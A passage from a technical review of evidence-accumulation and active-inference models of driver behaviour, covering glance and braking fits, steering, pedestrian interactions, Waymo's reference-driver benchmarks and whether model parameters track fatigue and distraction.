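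In the version that fitted the full data best, the gain K was 6.26, the offset M was 0.35 and the eyes-off-road weight w was 0.31. At a time-to-collision of 5 s, inverse tau is 0.2 per second. With eyes on the road, the total starts to rise at 6.26 × 0.2 − 0.35 = 0.90 per second. With eyes off the road, if the weight applies only to looming, it starts to rise at 0.31 × 6.26 × 0.2 − 0.35 = 0.04 per second. The driver still receives about a third of the looming input but makes almost no progress towards braking, because the offset stays the same. Looking away has a proportionally smaller effect in a more urgent conflict. At a time-to-collision of 2.5 s, the rates are 2.15 and 0.43, so the driver keeps about a fifth of the eyes-on-road rate, compared with about 4% at 5 s.

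The researchers fitted the model to 13 crashes and 39 near-crashes from SHRP2. They removed each driver's emergency braking from the recording and let the car carry on at constant speed, so that the model had to decide for itself when and how hard to brake. They also tested whether drivers who kept their eyes on the road throughout the event had a different gain from those who looked away. The scores below are AIC values with a correction for small samples:

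| Model | 13 crashes | All 52 events |
|---|---|---|
| Blind while looking away, one gain | 123.8 | 569.5 |
| Blind while looking away, two gains | 109.9 | 568.0 |
| Partial looming, one gain | 109.1 | 509.4 |
| Partial looming, two gains | 104.8 | 514.7 |

On all 52 events, partial looming improved the score by about 60 points, which is strong evidence that drivers are not completely blind during a glance. The looming weight, w, is less certain. With most other parameters held constant, the one-gain model gave a w between 0.31 and 0.36 on every set of events. With more parameters free and only the crashes to fit, two runs of the same model with leak gave 0.32 and 0.80. The estimated amount of side vision can therefore differ considerably depending on which other parameters the modeller lets vary.

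The crash data alone favoured a model with two gains, in which the gain was about six times lower for drivers who had watched the road throughout. Svärd and colleagues suggest drowsiness or wrong expectations as the cause, but selection could also produce this difference, as it could for brake lights. With all 52 events included, the two gains were nearly equal and the data favoured the simpler model with one gain.

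A single weight also assumes that how far the driver is looking from the road does not matter. Some evidence supports this. In *Detection and response to critical lead vehicle deceleration events with peripheral vision*, Svärd, Bärgman and Victor found that the time drivers took to look back at a braking car did not depend on how far it was to the side of their gaze.

Gaze can also change the balance between two sources of evidence. Lu, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Sensing Shapes Real-World Decision-Making through Dynamic Evidence Accumulation*, studied drivers on real roads using more than 370 minutes of recordings with eye tracking. A driver who wants to change lanes watches the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane. The model gives less weight to the vehicle the driver is not looking at, multiplying its value by 0.3 in the paper's lane-change illustrations. If the vehicle ahead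 has a value of 1 and the one behind a value of 2, a driver looking ahead weighs them as 1 and 0.6, so the less important vehicle temporarily has more influence.

The model predicted how often drivers changed lanes with an error of 0.021, compared with 0.024 for the attentional drift-diffusion model, an established laboratory model that also gives less weight to whatever the person is not looking at. The difference is small, and because both models use gaze, comparing them cannot show that gaze matters. The analysis is also partly circular, because Lu and colleagues used signs such as eye movements to identify some of the moments when drivers were considering a lane change, and then used eye movements to explain the decisions. Drivers may look at a vehicle because they already intend to move in front of it.

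### Measured costs and fitted costs

Letting the modeller freely choose how much the driver values the second task causes the same problem as a free aspiration level, because almost any glance length is optimal for some value. In the calculation above, a driver who looks away for 1.6 s instead of 1.2 s could be careless, or could value the second task three times as highly.

Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, treat how far ahead in time a driver plans as a limited resource. They recorded one person following a simulated car on 270 drives and divided the recordings into 12-second segments. For each segment, they chose the planning horizon of 2, 3 or 4 s that best reproduced the driving. The mix of horizons differed between traffic scenarios, and they concluded that the driver's mental resources varied over time. But stop-and-go traffic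 changes quickly, so a short horizon may reproduce the driving better there even if the driver's capacity is constant. The study had no separate measure of mental effort.

*A Resource-Rational Principle for Modeling Visual Attention Control* (Bai, 2026) models attention outside driving, in people who are reading or reading while walking. The reading model reproduces the range of differences between readers when Bai tunes its parameters for eyesight, memory and sensitivity to cost. This shows only that these factors could explain the differences.

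Lieder and Griffiths' procedure is open to this problem because the modeller revises the assumed limits and tries again when predictions fail. But the two authors accept that people may fall short of the best strategy even when the modeller has represented the limits reasonably. They cite laboratory work in which people who earned points for quick and accurate judgements gathered more evidence than the best decision boundary required. Because the researchers knew the rewards in advance, they could compare people with the optimum without guessing what people valued.

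Researchers could run a similar experiment with drivers. They could block the view for fixed periods to measure how fast each driver's lane position becomes uncertain, pay a known amount for each completed search and deduct a known amount for each lane departure. They could then predict each driver's glances with no free parameters. The 2020 multitasking experiment came close, since its instructions matched the model's rewards, but no one measured how much the drivers themselves cared about each goal.

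### Why optimal glances can be dangerous

A driver can adapt perfectly and still drive dangerously, because the optimum depends on what the driver values. In the glance calculation, a driver who uses the best glance length is outside the lane at the end of about 1.7 glances per hour of continuous multitasking. When the second task is worth three times as much to the driver, the number rises to 6.8, although the driver is still choosing optimally by their own values. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala state that their theory does not imply that multitasking at the wheel is the best or safest thing to do.

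Drivers also adapt to their learned estimate of risk rather than to the true risk. Jokinen and colleagues said their 2020 model takes risks for this reason, since neither the model nor a person has enough experience to estimate the dangers correctly. A simulated driver can leave the road thousands of times in training and learn from each departure, but a human driver may have only uneventful glances to learn from. A driver's utility may also give little weight to the harm to other people, such as a cyclist the car hits, even though that harm far outweighs the value of reading a message on the phone.

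Lane centring makes the difference between optimal and safe attention especially clear. The 2025 model penalises driving only for leaving the road and keeping the wrong speed, so a system that holds the lane removes most of the reason to look up. Real drivers may also have to respond to a braking car, a pedestrian or a system failure. For a driver looking at a screen, the values fitted by Svärd and colleagues imply that evidence of a closing gap hardly builds up until the collision is only a few seconds away.

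## From a decision to continuous control

A stand-alone model predicts one decision from its inputs, but not how the driver carries it out. For example, a model might correctly predict that a driver approaching a stationary car at 20 m/s begins braking 40 m away. With the same response time, braking at 5 m/s² stops the car just in time, but braking at 4 m/s² leads to a collision at about 9 m/s.

The model also leaves out what the driver does after first pressing the brake. A driver who starts braking at 3 m/s² will hit the car at that rate, but can see after a second that the gap is still closing too fast and avoid the crash by braking at 7 m/s² from then on. A model of the first press on the pedal cannot represent this correction, just as the left-turn model described earlier could not reverse a decision to stay. The model also leaves out how the other road user responds to the driver. *Modelling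 communication-enabled traffic interactions* contrasts its approach with traditional models, in which a driver responds to the surrounding traffic but does not influence it.

Ten of the 28 publications that Bontje and colleagues reviewed use embedded models, in which evidence accumulation is one part of a larger loop that also includes perception and control.

### Steering and braking in steps

People who track a moving target often hold still, move briefly and hold still again. Tustin recorded this pattern in 1947 in operators aiming a gun turret. Most models of steering and car following ignore it and change the control continuously:

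dC/dt = K P(t − τ).

C is the control, such as steering wheel angle, P is the driver's perceived need to change it, K is a gain and τ is a delay.

Markkula, Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors*, kept P but replaced the continuous response with a series of small decisions. The running total A follows

dA/dt = k (P − P_p) + noise,

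where P_p is the need for control that the driver expects to perceive at this moment, given the adjustments already made. The difference P − P_p is the prediction error. The total has one boundary for steering left and another for steering right. When it reaches either, the driver makes a single adjustment in proportion to the prediction error, the total returns to zero and accumulation starts again. Each adjustment lasts about 0.4 s, the average duration in earlier recordings of real and simulated driving.

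The prediction stops the driver from correcting the same error several times. In the researchers' simplest example, a person follows a target on a screen with a mouse, and the target jumps by one unit. With k = 20, the total reaches the boundary 0.05 s after the person perceives the jump. The hand starts to move 0.1 s later, and the person perceives the effect 0.05 s after that, so the perceived error stays the same for 0.15 s. Without a prediction, the total would reach the boundary three more times during this delay, and the person would move the mouse four times as far as needed. If the person expects the error to persist during the delay, the prediction error is zero and the total does not change.

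The researchers tested the theory on recordings from a driving simulator. Fifteen members of the public kept their lane on a straight rural road at about 97 km/h, and eight professional test drivers held a car near the limit of its grip on a circular track covered in snow. The recorded steering angle stayed the same from one sample to the next 91 per cent of the time in lane keeping and 46 per cent of the time on snow. These figures overstate how often the wheel was still, because the sensor recorded the angle in steps of 0.1°, sixty times a second. A wheel turning at 3° per second would show no change in half of the samples.

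A better test is to reconstruct the recorded steering from 0.4 s adjustments. About 1.1 adjustments per second reproduced lane keeping with an error below 0.33° for 99 per cent of the time. On snow, 2.0 per second gave an error below 5.0°. Enough small steps can also approximate a smooth movement, so drivers may not steer in steps even though steps are sufficient to describe their steering.

In lane keeping, the continuous rule based on the perceived need for control explained 14 per cent of the variation in how fast the wheel turned. The same perceived need explained 40 per cent of the variation in the size of individual adjustments, and 58 per cent once the researchers subtracted the driver's predictions. The improvement from 40 to 58 per cent was not statistically significant. The 14 and 40 per cent figures are not strictly comparable, because the continuous rule also has to account for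 the long periods without steering.

To find out what triggers an adjustment, Markkula and colleagues simulated 30 minutes of lane keeping and compared the size and timing of the adjustments with those of the human drivers. They also tested a threshold model, in which the driver adjusted the wheel whenever a noisy prediction error exceeded a set value and a minimum time had passed. The accumulation model fitted better, scoring 451 against 593 on a measure where lower is better, although the threshold model had one more free parameter. The threshold model produced most of its adjustments as soon as the minimum time had passed, and it did not reproduce the large adjustments that drivers sometimes made after a long pause.

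The comparison was approximate because one set of parameters had to represent all 15 drivers, and Bontje and colleagues call its support for accumulation tentative. They also describe a 2023 study by Goodridge and others of steering towards bends, in which the start of steering depended on how fast the error grew, which a fixed threshold does not predict.

Durrani and Lee applied the same idea to speed in *A new car-following model with incorporation of Markkula's framework of sensorimotor control*. In their version of the Intelligent Driver Model, the need for a different acceleration accumulates, and the driver changes the acceleration only when the total reaches a boundary. They compared it with the original and two other car-following models, using data from 50 simulator drivers and vehicle trajectories recorded in real traffic. Their version reproduced the shape of the drivers' speed,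 acceleration and spacing better than the other models, but it had the lowest pointwise error (the average distance between the predicted and recorded values at each instant) only when drivers approached a stopped vehicle.

Pointwise error can be larger for a model that reproduces a driver's braking pattern slightly late than for one that misses the pattern entirely. Suppose a driver alternates between coasting for 2 s and braking at 1 m/s² for 2 s. A model that brakes constantly at 0.5 m/s² never matches the driver, but its typical (root-mean-square) error is only 0.5 m/s². A model that produces the driver's pattern one second late has an error of 0.71 m/s². This may explain part of the result, but a realistic pattern with the wrong timing is of little use in a simulation that has to predict the gap between two cars at a given moment.

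### Models of two road users

The steering and car-following models close the loop between the driver and the car, but the traffic around them doesn't react. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, modelled a driver and a pedestrian whose paths cross. They began with five habits established by earlier studies. Drivers who yield often brake harder than they need to and stop short, and drivers who refuse to yield may speed up. Pedestrians often slow down before crossing, whether the car yields or keeps its speed. They also often step out before a yielding car has stopped.

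In the simplest version of the model, each person adjusts speed in steps and picks the adjustment with the highest value over the next 0.5 s. Progress adds value, while a collision course, discomfort and breaking priority rules reduce it. The researchers then added assumptions and checked which habits appeared:

| Version | Habits reproduced | Habits still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Value over 0.5 s | Slowing before a yielding car, crossing before it stops | The other three |
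| Beliefs about the other person's intentions added | In some versions, slowing before a car that keeps its speed | Stopping short, speeding up |
| Value over a longer future, and beliefs about how the other will react to one's own actions | Stopping short, speeding up slightly, and the first two | Slowing before a car that keeps its speed |
| Noisy perception added | Slowing before a car that keeps its speed | |

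Stopping short requires both assumptions in the third row. A driver who has to give way wants the pedestrian to cross quickly, so that the car need not stop completely. Braking harder makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, and so more likely. A driver who looks only half a second ahead cannot foresee this benefit, and a driver who ignores the pedestrian's reaction has no reason to brake harder.

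Perceptual noise makes pedestrians cautious because crossing loses more apparent value when they underestimate a car's arrival time than it gains when they overestimate it. Suppose a car is 3 s away and crossing is worth +1 to a pedestrian who sees this accurately. If the pedestrian is equally likely to judge the time as 2.5, 3 or 3.5 s, and crossing seems worth −10, +1 and +1.2 in the three cases, the average is −2.6, so the pedestrian slows down although the gap is safe. Adding the same amount of noise directly to the values did not have this effect, because it made the pedestrian as likely to speed up as to slow down.

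These tests were lenient, because the researchers searched a wide range of parameter values and checked only whether a version could produce each habit at all. They then compared the versions with 7,200 crossing trials from 60 people in a virtual-reality simulator, where crossing times clustered around two peaks. Only versions with both evidence accumulation and Bayesian perception, in which the road user combines noisy observations with earlier beliefs, reproduced this pattern. The final model also predicted who would go first in a separate dataset.

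Bontje and colleagues describe another test, from 2023, in which Schumann and others applied the model to gap acceptance. The model predicted trajectories better than data-driven models did, but it predicted decisions no better, and the researchers did not test how much evidence accumulation contributed.

Driver–driver interactions raise the same problem. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* simulates two drivers who influence each other as they merge on a motorway. The model represents their communication explicitly, does not assume that they are rational, and covers their decisions, safety margins and use of the controls.

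### Active inference

Interaction models combine separate theories of perception, value and choice. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston created, tries to derive all three from the single principle that an animal acts to keep its surprise low over time. An animal can survive only in certain states and acts to remain in them. The theory treats its preference for these states as an expectation of being in them. A fish expects to be in water, so being out of water is both unpleasant and surprising for it. An animal that keeps its surprise low therefore also gets what it prefers.

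A driver has to plan, so what matters is the surprise that each plan is likely to bring. Active inference scores a plan by its expected free energy:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value).

The driver chooses the plan with the lowest score. Pragmatic value measures how well the observations the driver expects under the plan match the driver's preferences. It is the average logarithm of the probability of those observations under these preferences. For example, if a driver's preferred speed is normally distributed with a mean of 15 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, driving at 14 m/s instead of 15 m/s lowers the pragmatic value by 1²/(2 × 0.5²) = 2.

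Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn. Suppose that a driver approaching a parked lorry thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a pedestrian is standing behind it. A plan that gives a clear view settles the question and has an epistemic value of

−0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.33.

A plan that leaves the view blocked has an epistemic value of 0, so the driver has a reason to slow down or move out for a better view even if no pedestrian has appeared. If the chance of a hidden pedestrian is only 1 per cent, the clear view has an epistemic value of 0.06, and the driver has less reason to change plan.

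*Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, by Engström and colleagues, applied this to blocked views and to glances away from the road. The glance calculation in the previous section, in which uncertainty about lane position reaches 0.25 m after 1 s, illustrates the second case. If a look at the road shows the position to within 0.05 m, its epistemic value is about 1.0 after 0.25 s of looking away, 1.6 after 1 s and 2.3 after 4 s. A driver for whom continuing the second task is worth 2 on the same scale looks up after about 2.1 s. In resource-rational models, by contrast, a look at the road is valued only for the lane departures it prevents.

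Engström and colleagues designed this model for routine driving, and in an emergency its simulated driver would react too fast to be human.

### Avoiding a collision

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) extended the routine-driving model to emergencies in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, the published version of the 2025 study behind Waymo's ReD. The simulated driver goes through the same sequence every 0.2 s.

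In the first step, perception, the driver sees only the angle that the other car fills and how fast that angle grows. The driver cannot detect growth below about 0.002 rad/s, so for a car 1.72 m wide, closing speeds of up to about 3 m/s at 50 m and 0.8 m/s at 25 m go unnoticed.

The driver then imagines 75 possible futures for the other car over the next 6 s. The car's steering and braking vary randomly across these futures, but the driver favours those in which it follows the rules, for instance by staying in its lane. Without this tendency, every car in the next lane would seem about to swerve. Once the other car breaks a rule, the driver stops relying on that rule and considers everything the car could physically do.

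Evidence accumulation determines when the driver abandons the current plan. At each step, the model compares the pragmatic value of the plan with the highest value possible and adds the shortfall, multiplied by a drift parameter λ, to a running total. The driver extends the existing plan by one step at a time until the total reaches a boundary of 1. At the fitted λ of about 1.1 millionths, this takes six steps, or 1.2 s, for a shortfall of 150,000 and 0.6 s for a shortfall of 300,000. The total has no noise or leak, unlike in most accumulation models.

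When the total reaches the boundary, the driver makes a new plan. The model generates 100 random plans, keeps the best ten, generates 100 more that resemble them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The small number of plans represents the limits on human thinking under time pressure, and it means the chosen plan is often good but not the best. Switching between the accelerator and the brake takes another 0.2 s.

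The driver's preferences determine which plan wins. Using the published parameter values, these are the reductions in pragmatic value for a single 0.2 s step:

| Situation | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Driving 1 m/s below the preferred speed | 2 |
| Standing still when the preferred speed is 15 m/s | 450 |
| Standing still when the preferred speed is 25 m/s | 1,250 |
| Braking at 5 m/s² | 1,250 |
| Driving on a lane marking or in the opposing lane | 1,000 |
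| Having hit another car at 10 m/s | 10,000 |
| Leaving the road | 15,000 |

The simulated driver mostly brakes at low speeds and swerves at high speeds, partly because stopping from 15 m/s carries a smaller penalty per step than entering another lane, while stopping from 25 m/s carries a larger one.

### Three emergencies

The researchers compared the model with human behaviour in three kinds of conflict. In the simplest, the car ahead brakes hard. In one run at 15 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 s, the simulated driver took 0.6 s to notice the braking, 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 s to move the foot, for a response time of 1.4 s. Across 896 runs, response times increased with the time gap much as they did in a meta-analysis of human studies. The model also braked harder in more urgent conflicts, as drivers did in recordings of real emergencies. At time gaps of 1.5 s or less, the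 model's response time stayed near 1 s, but the human data do not cover the shortest gaps. Researchers have not measured in enough detail when people swerve instead of braking, so this part of the model is a prediction.

In the second conflict, an oncoming car drifts across the road. A simulator study in Leeds tested three versions, each with 21 or 22 people. When the car crossed at a steep angle, most people escaped by steering towards the opposite lane, and when it only partly entered their lane, they steered towards the shoulder. In the intermediate version, most people crashed. The simulated driver showed the same pattern and crashed in 82 per cent of runs of the intermediate version. The driver cannot tell whether the oncoming car will keep coming or return to its lane, so every escape route seems dangerous until it is too late.

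The model's median response times were close to people's, but it did not reproduce how people's steering times varied between the three versions. In the version with the slightest drift, the model usually steered at least half a second later than people did.

The third conflict comes from the experiment in Guelph, Canada, in which a car turns right at a red light into the path of a driver who has priority. The researchers used only each of the 52 participants' first emergency, because participants came to expect the conflict in later ones. The turning car pulled away from the stop line in one version and arrived without stopping in the other. Both the simulated driver and the participants usually avoided a crash in the first version and often crashed in the second. Their median response times generally differed by 0.2 s or less.

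The 13 hand-tuned parameters kept their values from the first two conflicts, which makes the match more convincing. But for each conflict, the researchers wrote in the rule that the other car should follow, which here was to give way. Without that rule, the simulated driver avoided nearly every crash at the junction.

### Removing one mechanism at a time

Schumann and colleagues also ran versions of the model that each lacked one mechanism:

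| Mechanism removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | Much faster responses in all three conflicts |
| Random variation in the other car's imagined behaviour | No crashes with the drifting car or at the junction |
| Time to move the foot between pedals | Braking about 0.2 s sooner |
| Looming, replaced by direct perception of distance and speed | Faster braking at long time gaps |
| Lower limit on visible looming | Faster braking at long time gaps |
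| Expectation that others follow the rules | Almost no junction crashes, but excessive caution in normal traffic |
| Epistemic value | Almost no change |

Without accumulation, the simulated driver made a new plan every 0.2 s and reacted as soon as the other car's behaviour changed. The faster reactions prevented all the crashes in the junction version where the other car didn't stop, although people often crashed there. They also caused crashes that people avoided. When the oncoming car drifted only slightly into the lane, the simulated driver braked at once, stopped and could no longer steer out of the way.

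This is good evidence that drivers do not change plans instantly, but weaker evidence for accumulation in particular. The researchers tuned the other parameters with accumulation in place and did not retune them after removing it. They also did not try replacing accumulation with a fixed delay or a threshold on momentary surprise. A version with a well-chosen delay might have done nearly as well in these conflicts, although the braking experiments described earlier suggest that it would do poorly across conflicts that develop at different speeds.

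The negligible effect of epistemic value also limits what the study can show about active inference. In these emergencies, a driver can do little to find out what the other car will do. The researchers accept that, without epistemic value, their model resembles a standard robotics method for planning under uncertainty. This value of information is the most distinctive part of the theory. It matters in situations such as blocked views, but the three comparisons with people did not include such situations.

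Two parameters, λ and the penalty for a collision, have by far the largest influence on the model's behaviour. Moderate changes to λ can worsen the predicted response times by seconds. The researchers call tuning by hand impractical on a larger scale. Wei, McDonald and colleagues show in *An active inference model of car following* that a model of this type can learn its parameters from recordings. Their model predicted how drivers used the controls significantly better than the Intelligent Driver Model and about as accurately as neural networks in three of four evaluations.

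The emergency model's response times also varied less than people's, probably because a single set of parameters represented every driver. Each conflict involved only one other vehicle, whose driver did not react, so the model cannot yet represent a negotiation like the one between the driver and pedestrian in Markkula and Lin's work.

### Simulated drivers as a standard for automated ones

A model that drives through a whole conflict can serve as a behavioural reference model because it predicts both when the driver responds and whether a crash follows. The reference models in United Nations Regulation 157 are simpler, and one of them uses the fixed delay described at the start of the report. Olleja and colleagues tested that kind of model on near-crashes from real traffic. According to Bontje and colleagues, it began to brake later than the human drivers had.

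A reference driver who brakes late makes the standard easier to pass. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, each half-second of delay uses up 5 m. A regulator might then classify a crash as unpreventable although ordinary drivers would have avoided it. The choice of events may exaggerate the difference between the reference driver and real drivers, because near-crashes are by definition conflicts in which someone reacted in time. But Olleja and colleagues suspected that the drivers in these events were less safe than a competent and careful driver. If so, it is hard to call a reference driver who reacts even later competent.

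Waymo's NIEON model does not have a fixed delay. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, used it to judge Waymo's vehicles. They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated 16 conflicts in which a driver had to respond to someone else's dangerous behaviour. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and NIEON prevented 10, a difference of only two conflicts. The software cut the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON by 84 per cent. The simulations begin once the conflict exists, so they do not measure how often each driver would get into one.

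Waymo says that ReD, NIEON's successor, needs no human annotators, so the company could apply it to thousands of scenarios. It also says ReD can represent a driver who anticipates trouble and never enters the conflict. The three comparisons with people do not test this second claim, because each begins after the other car has started the conflict.

Waymo has a direct interest in how well the benchmark performs. It develops the model, uses it to assess its own vehicles and is working with regulators and the standards organisation SAE to build consensus on how to use such models. Four of the seven people who wrote the ReD study work at Waymo, and the other three are at Delft University of Technology. A moderate change to λ can shift response times so much that whoever sets it has considerable control over how hard the test is.

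Other researchers can check the results because the study includes its parameter values and Waymo has released the research code. However, the code's licence doesn't permit commercial use, which limits what a rival manufacturer can do with it. Waymo's announcement contains no parameter values for the version it uses in its own assessments. A more convincing safeguard would be for an independent body to fit the model to human drivers and fix its parameters before any manufacturer tested its vehicles against it.

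Even an independent body would have to decide whom the model should represent. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as having excellent driving ability, which is best judged in critical situations. By this definition, a less skilled driver is a poor reference, and using an overcautious driver as the reference would make automated vehicles impractical.

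The emergency model aims instead to behave as the participants did. It crashes in 82 per cent of the middle drifts, as most people would, so it describes drivers well. As a benchmark, though, it would make a vehicle that crashed just as often look acceptable. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate in this conflict fell to 52 per cent. That version might be closer to a highly competent driver, but it matches people less well. Data on human behaviour cannot settle which version a regulator should use.

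Real traffic also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In the Canadian experiment, about one in ten participants showed no noticeable reaction before crashing with the car that did not stop, and the researchers suggest they may have been distracted. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no real person is as consistently attentive as NIEON. Such a benchmark is therefore stricter than a comparison with the whole population of drivers.

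Suppose that attentive drivers crash in 40 of 100 conflicts, and that one driver in ten fails to react and always crashes. Drivers overall then crash in 0.9 × 40 + 10 = 46 of 100 conflicts. An automated vehicle that crashes in 43 would make the roads safer if it replaced a random mix of drivers, but it would still crash more often than an attentive driver. Forecasting the number of crashes in a city requires a model of all drivers, including the inattentive ones whom a benchmark based on attentive drivers leaves out.

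Driving well also takes more than avoiding crashes. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticise virtual testing for concentrating on collision avoidance. They propose an evaluation framework that also covers driving as a whole and that regulators could keep using once autonomous vehicles are on the road.

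## Whether the parameters track fatigue, arousal and distraction

A simulation of everyday traffic needs tired, distracted and hurried drivers as well as attentive ones. A modeller could create them in an accumulation model by, for example, lowering the drift for a tired driver or the decision boundary for one in a hurry. This works only if the same parameters change when real drivers become tired or hurried, and a good fit to the braking of alert participants does not show that they do.

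### What a mapping has to show

The usual interpretations of the parameters do not assign fatigue, arousal and distraction to one parameter each, even in theory. Myers and colleagues, for example, link attention to the drift but also name momentary fluctuations in attention as a source of noise.

An experiment supports interpreting a parameter as a measure of a mental state if changing the state changes that parameter (convergent validity) and leaves the others unchanged (discriminant validity). The change should also appear in individuals, not only in the group average, and should agree with a measure of the state that was not used to fit the model.

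The second requirement, that other parameters stay put, is the hardest to test with braking. Suppose that a driver who is waiting to turn left faces a safe gap, with a drift of 1 and boundaries at ±1. Weaker evidence and greater caution can slow this driver down by exactly the same amount:

| Driver | Drift | Boundary | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal state | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
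| Takes in weaker evidence | 0.7 | 1 | 80% | 0.86 s |
| Is more cautious | 1 | 1.085 | 90% | 0.86 s |

When drivers choose between responses, their errors distinguish weaker evidence from caution, because weaker evidence leads to more errors and caution to fewer. A driver behind a braking car has no wrong choice to make, so the researcher has to tell the two explanations apart using only the shape of the response-time distribution.

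### A blinded test of the modellers

Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, tested how well experts can infer from people's responses what changed in an experiment. Twenty psychology students judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, in 18 blocks of 156 trials. The researchers varied how many dots moved together, told the students to be either fast or accurate, and in some blocks made one direction twice as common as the other. From the responses they built 14 data sets, each with two conditions that differed in difficulty, caution, bias or a combination of these, or did not differ.

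Seventeen teams received the data sets without knowing what the researchers had changed. For each data set, they judged whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each team made 56 judgements, and on average 71 per cent were correct. The correct answer was a change for only 27 of the 56, so a team that always answered "no change" would have scored 52 per cent. The best team scored 84 per cent with one of the simplest methods, which uses the means and variances of the response times. No two teams followed the same procedure.

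When the instructions had changed only the students' caution, teams that used drift-diffusion models tended to wrongly report a longer non-decision time as well. Teams that used the linear ballistic accumulator, in which each option has its own total that rises without moment-to-moment noise, tended to wrongly report that the task had become easier. If the same happens with drivers, the choice of model could determine whether a careful driver appears slow to move or quick to take in evidence.

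Some of the answers scored as errors may have been correct. People who try to be accurate may also concentrate harder, which would raise the drift, or check their movement before making it, which would lengthen non-decision time. Dutilh and colleagues rescored the answers under other assumptions. When they assumed that caution also lengthens non-decision time, the simpler drift-diffusion analyses averaged 83 per cent correct and the linear ballistic ones 56 per cent. The behavioural data alone could not show which scoring was right.

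In three data sets the students had stopped favouring the more common direction when they were trying to be accurate, which is probably why most teams did not detect a bias. Manipulations can also fail in driving research, where a participant told to hurry may not feel hurried. Researchers therefore have to check that a manipulation worked before they interpret a parameter that did not change.

The exercise was also easier than the problem driving researchers face, because each student completed about 2,800 trials, the evidence stayed constant within a trial, and every trial had a right and a wrong answer.

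### Pooled fits and short recordings

Few traffic studies could have detected a change of state in an individual driver. Of the 28 publications in the review by Bontje and colleagues, only seven report any fits to a single participant or a single drive. Fourteen others report pooled fits, one reuses pooled parameters without refitting them, and six do not estimate accumulator parameters from the data they analyse.

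Pooling data across drivers can make a drop in some drivers' drift look like more variable drift in all of them. Suppose half of a group have a constant drift of 4 and the other half a constant drift of 2. A pooled fit would give a mean drift of 3 that varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. If a night without sleep lowers the drift of the slower half to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the pooled mean falls to 2.5 and the standard deviation rises to 1.5. Sleep loss would then appear to make drivers more erratic, although no driver's drift became more variable.

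A hierarchical fit avoids this by combining each person's data with the group's. In the simplest case, the weight that a person's own data receive is

τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation between people and s is the uncertainty of the person's own estimate. If drivers' boundaries differ by 0.3 and one driver's estimate is uncertain by 0.1, that driver's own data get 90 per cent of the weight. If the estimate is uncertain by 0.3, they get 50 per cent, and the group average supplies the rest. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also makes an unusually tired driver with few responses look more like everyone else.

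Theisen and colleagues ran the review's only hierarchical analysis, and its results agreed with their pooled fits. But the analysis concerned the effect of the gap on pedestrians, so this agreement does not show whether pooling would distort the effect of fatigue. Bontje and colleagues cite Bachmann and van Maanen (2024), who model differences between participants as random effects and warn that few or noisy observations make it hard to trace an effect to one parameter. Bontje and colleagues add that traffic researchers have made little use of the proposed remedies.

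The number of responses needed depends on the parameter. Published experiments with the drift-diffusion model range from fewer than 100 to several thousand trials per person, according to *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*. *Modeling across-trial variability in the Wald drift rate parameter* reports a test of one-boundary models on 30 simulated participants with known parameters. The fits recovered the boundary, the non-decision time and the mean drift closely with 1,200 trials per participant, but less closely with 120. The variability of the drift remained uncertain even with 1,200.

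In the simulator experiment that Ratcliff and Strayer analysed, the car ahead braked 40 times in about 18 minutes. At that rate, 1,200 braking responses would take about nine hours, and a driver who started rested would be tired by the end.

Ratcliff and Strayer measured how reliable estimates from shorter recordings are. Their 34 students braked behind a simulated car, steered around it, and took the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a counter starts on a screen after a random wait and the person presses a key to stop it. Each task gave between 111 and 206 responses per student on average. Students who were slow in one task tended to be slow in the others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 for mean response time, 0.44 for drift and 0.42 for non-decision time.

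The researchers showed by simulation that a true correlation of 0.75 between two tasks would come out at about 0.42 to 0.45 with this much data. If the estimates are equally noisy in both tasks, roughly two-fifths of the variation between students' estimates was fitting error. The correlations between parameters were also erratic, with some near zero, until the researchers grouped the fastest tenth of responses together in the fit. People do seem to differ stably in these parameters, but estimates from a recording of this length are too imprecise to show a modest change in a single driver.

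### Sleep loss

The best-supported link is between sleep loss and drift, and the evidence comes from the vigilance test. In *Diffusion model for one-choice reaction-time tasks* (2011), Ratcliff and Van Dongen fitted a one-boundary model in which the drift varies from trial to trial. One analysis used more than 2,000 responses per person for each response time distribution. Another used tests given every two hours during 36 hours without sleep. Sleep loss mainly lowered the drift, which rose and fell with predictions of alertness from a separate source.

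The model explains why tired people have lapses as well as slightly slower responses. If the drift varies around its mean, it falls below zero on some trials, and the total can then reach the boundary only through noise. The drift is negative on about 0.1 per cent of trials when its mean is three times its standard deviation, on 2.3 per cent when the ratio is 2, and on 16 per cent when it is 1. A tired person therefore responds almost normally most of the time and occasionally very late or not at all. Because a one-boundary model cannot determine the drift and its variability separately from the boundary, the test shows a fall in this ratio rather than in the drift itself.

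This evidence meets more of the requirements than most. The researchers changed the participants' state, had enough data to fit individuals, and compared the result with predicted alertness, which was not part of the fit. That comparison is weaker than one with a measurement taken from the same person at the same time.

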